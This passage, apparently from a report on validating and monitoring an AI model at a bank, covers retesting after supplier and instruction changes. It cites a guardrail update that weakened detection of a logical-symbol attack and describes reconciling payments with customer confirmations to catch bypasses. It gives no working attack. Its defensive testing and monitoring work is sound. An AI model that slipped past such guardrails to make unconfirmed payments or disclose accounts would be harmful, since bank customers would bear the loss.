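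A supplier's tests of an update don't replace the bank's own. When OpenAI updated two GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, it ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings used in deployment, because most use occurs at those settings. A bank that uses a higher setting needs its own results for that setting.

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests that banks may reassess a use of AI when material changes occur. The invented bank has decided in advance which changes require a test:

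| Change | Test before release |
|---|---|
| New model version or supplier | Full grid, with specialist campaigns in critical categories |
| New standing instructions to the model | Fixed tests in every category, plus legitimate inputs |
| New filter, threshold or filter order | Every category the filter affects, plus legitimate inputs |
| New tool or wider permission | Review of the critical list, then full tests of the new actions |
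| New language, file type or route | Full tests of the new combinations in critical categories |

A small change in instructions can make a model much worse at meeting requirements. Commey tested whether answers from a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, met requirements for content and citations to supplied documents. The model passed 26 of 30 cases, but only 9 after Commey added generic rules to the user's prompt. The test was small and measured answer quality rather than resistance to attack, but a bank might depend on a similar requirement to keep an assistant's answers about investments within approved text.

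Updating a guardrail can also weaken it. After Sangfor's second update, which added recognition of misinformation about territory, the guardrail's F1 score on a published attack that used logical symbols fell from 78.2 to 70.8. F1 combines two kinds of error, so the guardrail may have missed more attacks, blocked more harmless requests or both. Sangfor's release check required a score of at least 95 on the new threat and a fall of no more than five points on any earlier one. The check did not cover the attack with logical symbols because it was not yet among those threats. A bank's release check should therefore include attacks that the bank has not yet tried to defend against.

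Some changes happen without the bank's knowledge, so its contract should require the supplier to keep the model version fixed and give notice before changing it. The bank can also run a short fixed test every day. Commey recommends sets of 50 to 200 cases, which are small enough to run on every change. Such a test can reveal a sudden collapse in a guardrail, but 200 independent attempts would miss a bypass that works 0.5% of the time in about 37% of runs.

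Minor changes can also add up, and attackers learn new methods even if the platform stays the same. The invented bank therefore repeats the full test after ten minor changes or six months, whichever comes first.

### Monitoring after approval

Once the platform is live, the bank can match every payment the assistant makes with a record of the customer's confirmation. Any payment without one is a bypass. Because this check covers all payments, it can find failures too rare to appear in a test of a few thousand attempts. To find improper disclosures, the bank can compare the accounts mentioned in each answer with those the customer is entitled to see. No equivalent record exists to show when the assistant has encouraged self-harm, so people need to review the conversations that a filter flags and a random sample of the rest.

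The bank should switch off the affected function and start the six steps again after a single confirmed bypass in a critical category. Staff should practise the switch-off before launch. Morrison Foerster reports that, for more consequential uses, the OCC's framework suggests banks may document and test how they would contain a failure, suspend the system and recover.

Sangfor's system also looks for new kinds of harmful content by grouping unusual conversations, but it sends a group to human reviewers only once the group has at least 30 conversations. That threshold is sensible for spotting a new topic among millions of messages, but far too high for unconfirmed payments, where one case is enough to warrant review.

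Validators should also use incidents to improve the next test. At the invented bank, they remove customers' details from each input that caused a failure and add it to the set of old failures, which the engineers can see. The validators then write new variants and keep those secret from the engineers.

If the permission check rejects a payment that the model should never have requested, the customer's message may also suggest new test inputs. Complaints about blocked payments can supply legitimate requests to test. However, logs and complaints mostly reveal failures that somebody has noticed or that an automatic check can recognise. If customers report no disclosures for a month, attackers may have stopped trying, or they may have found a method that the bank's checks don't detect.
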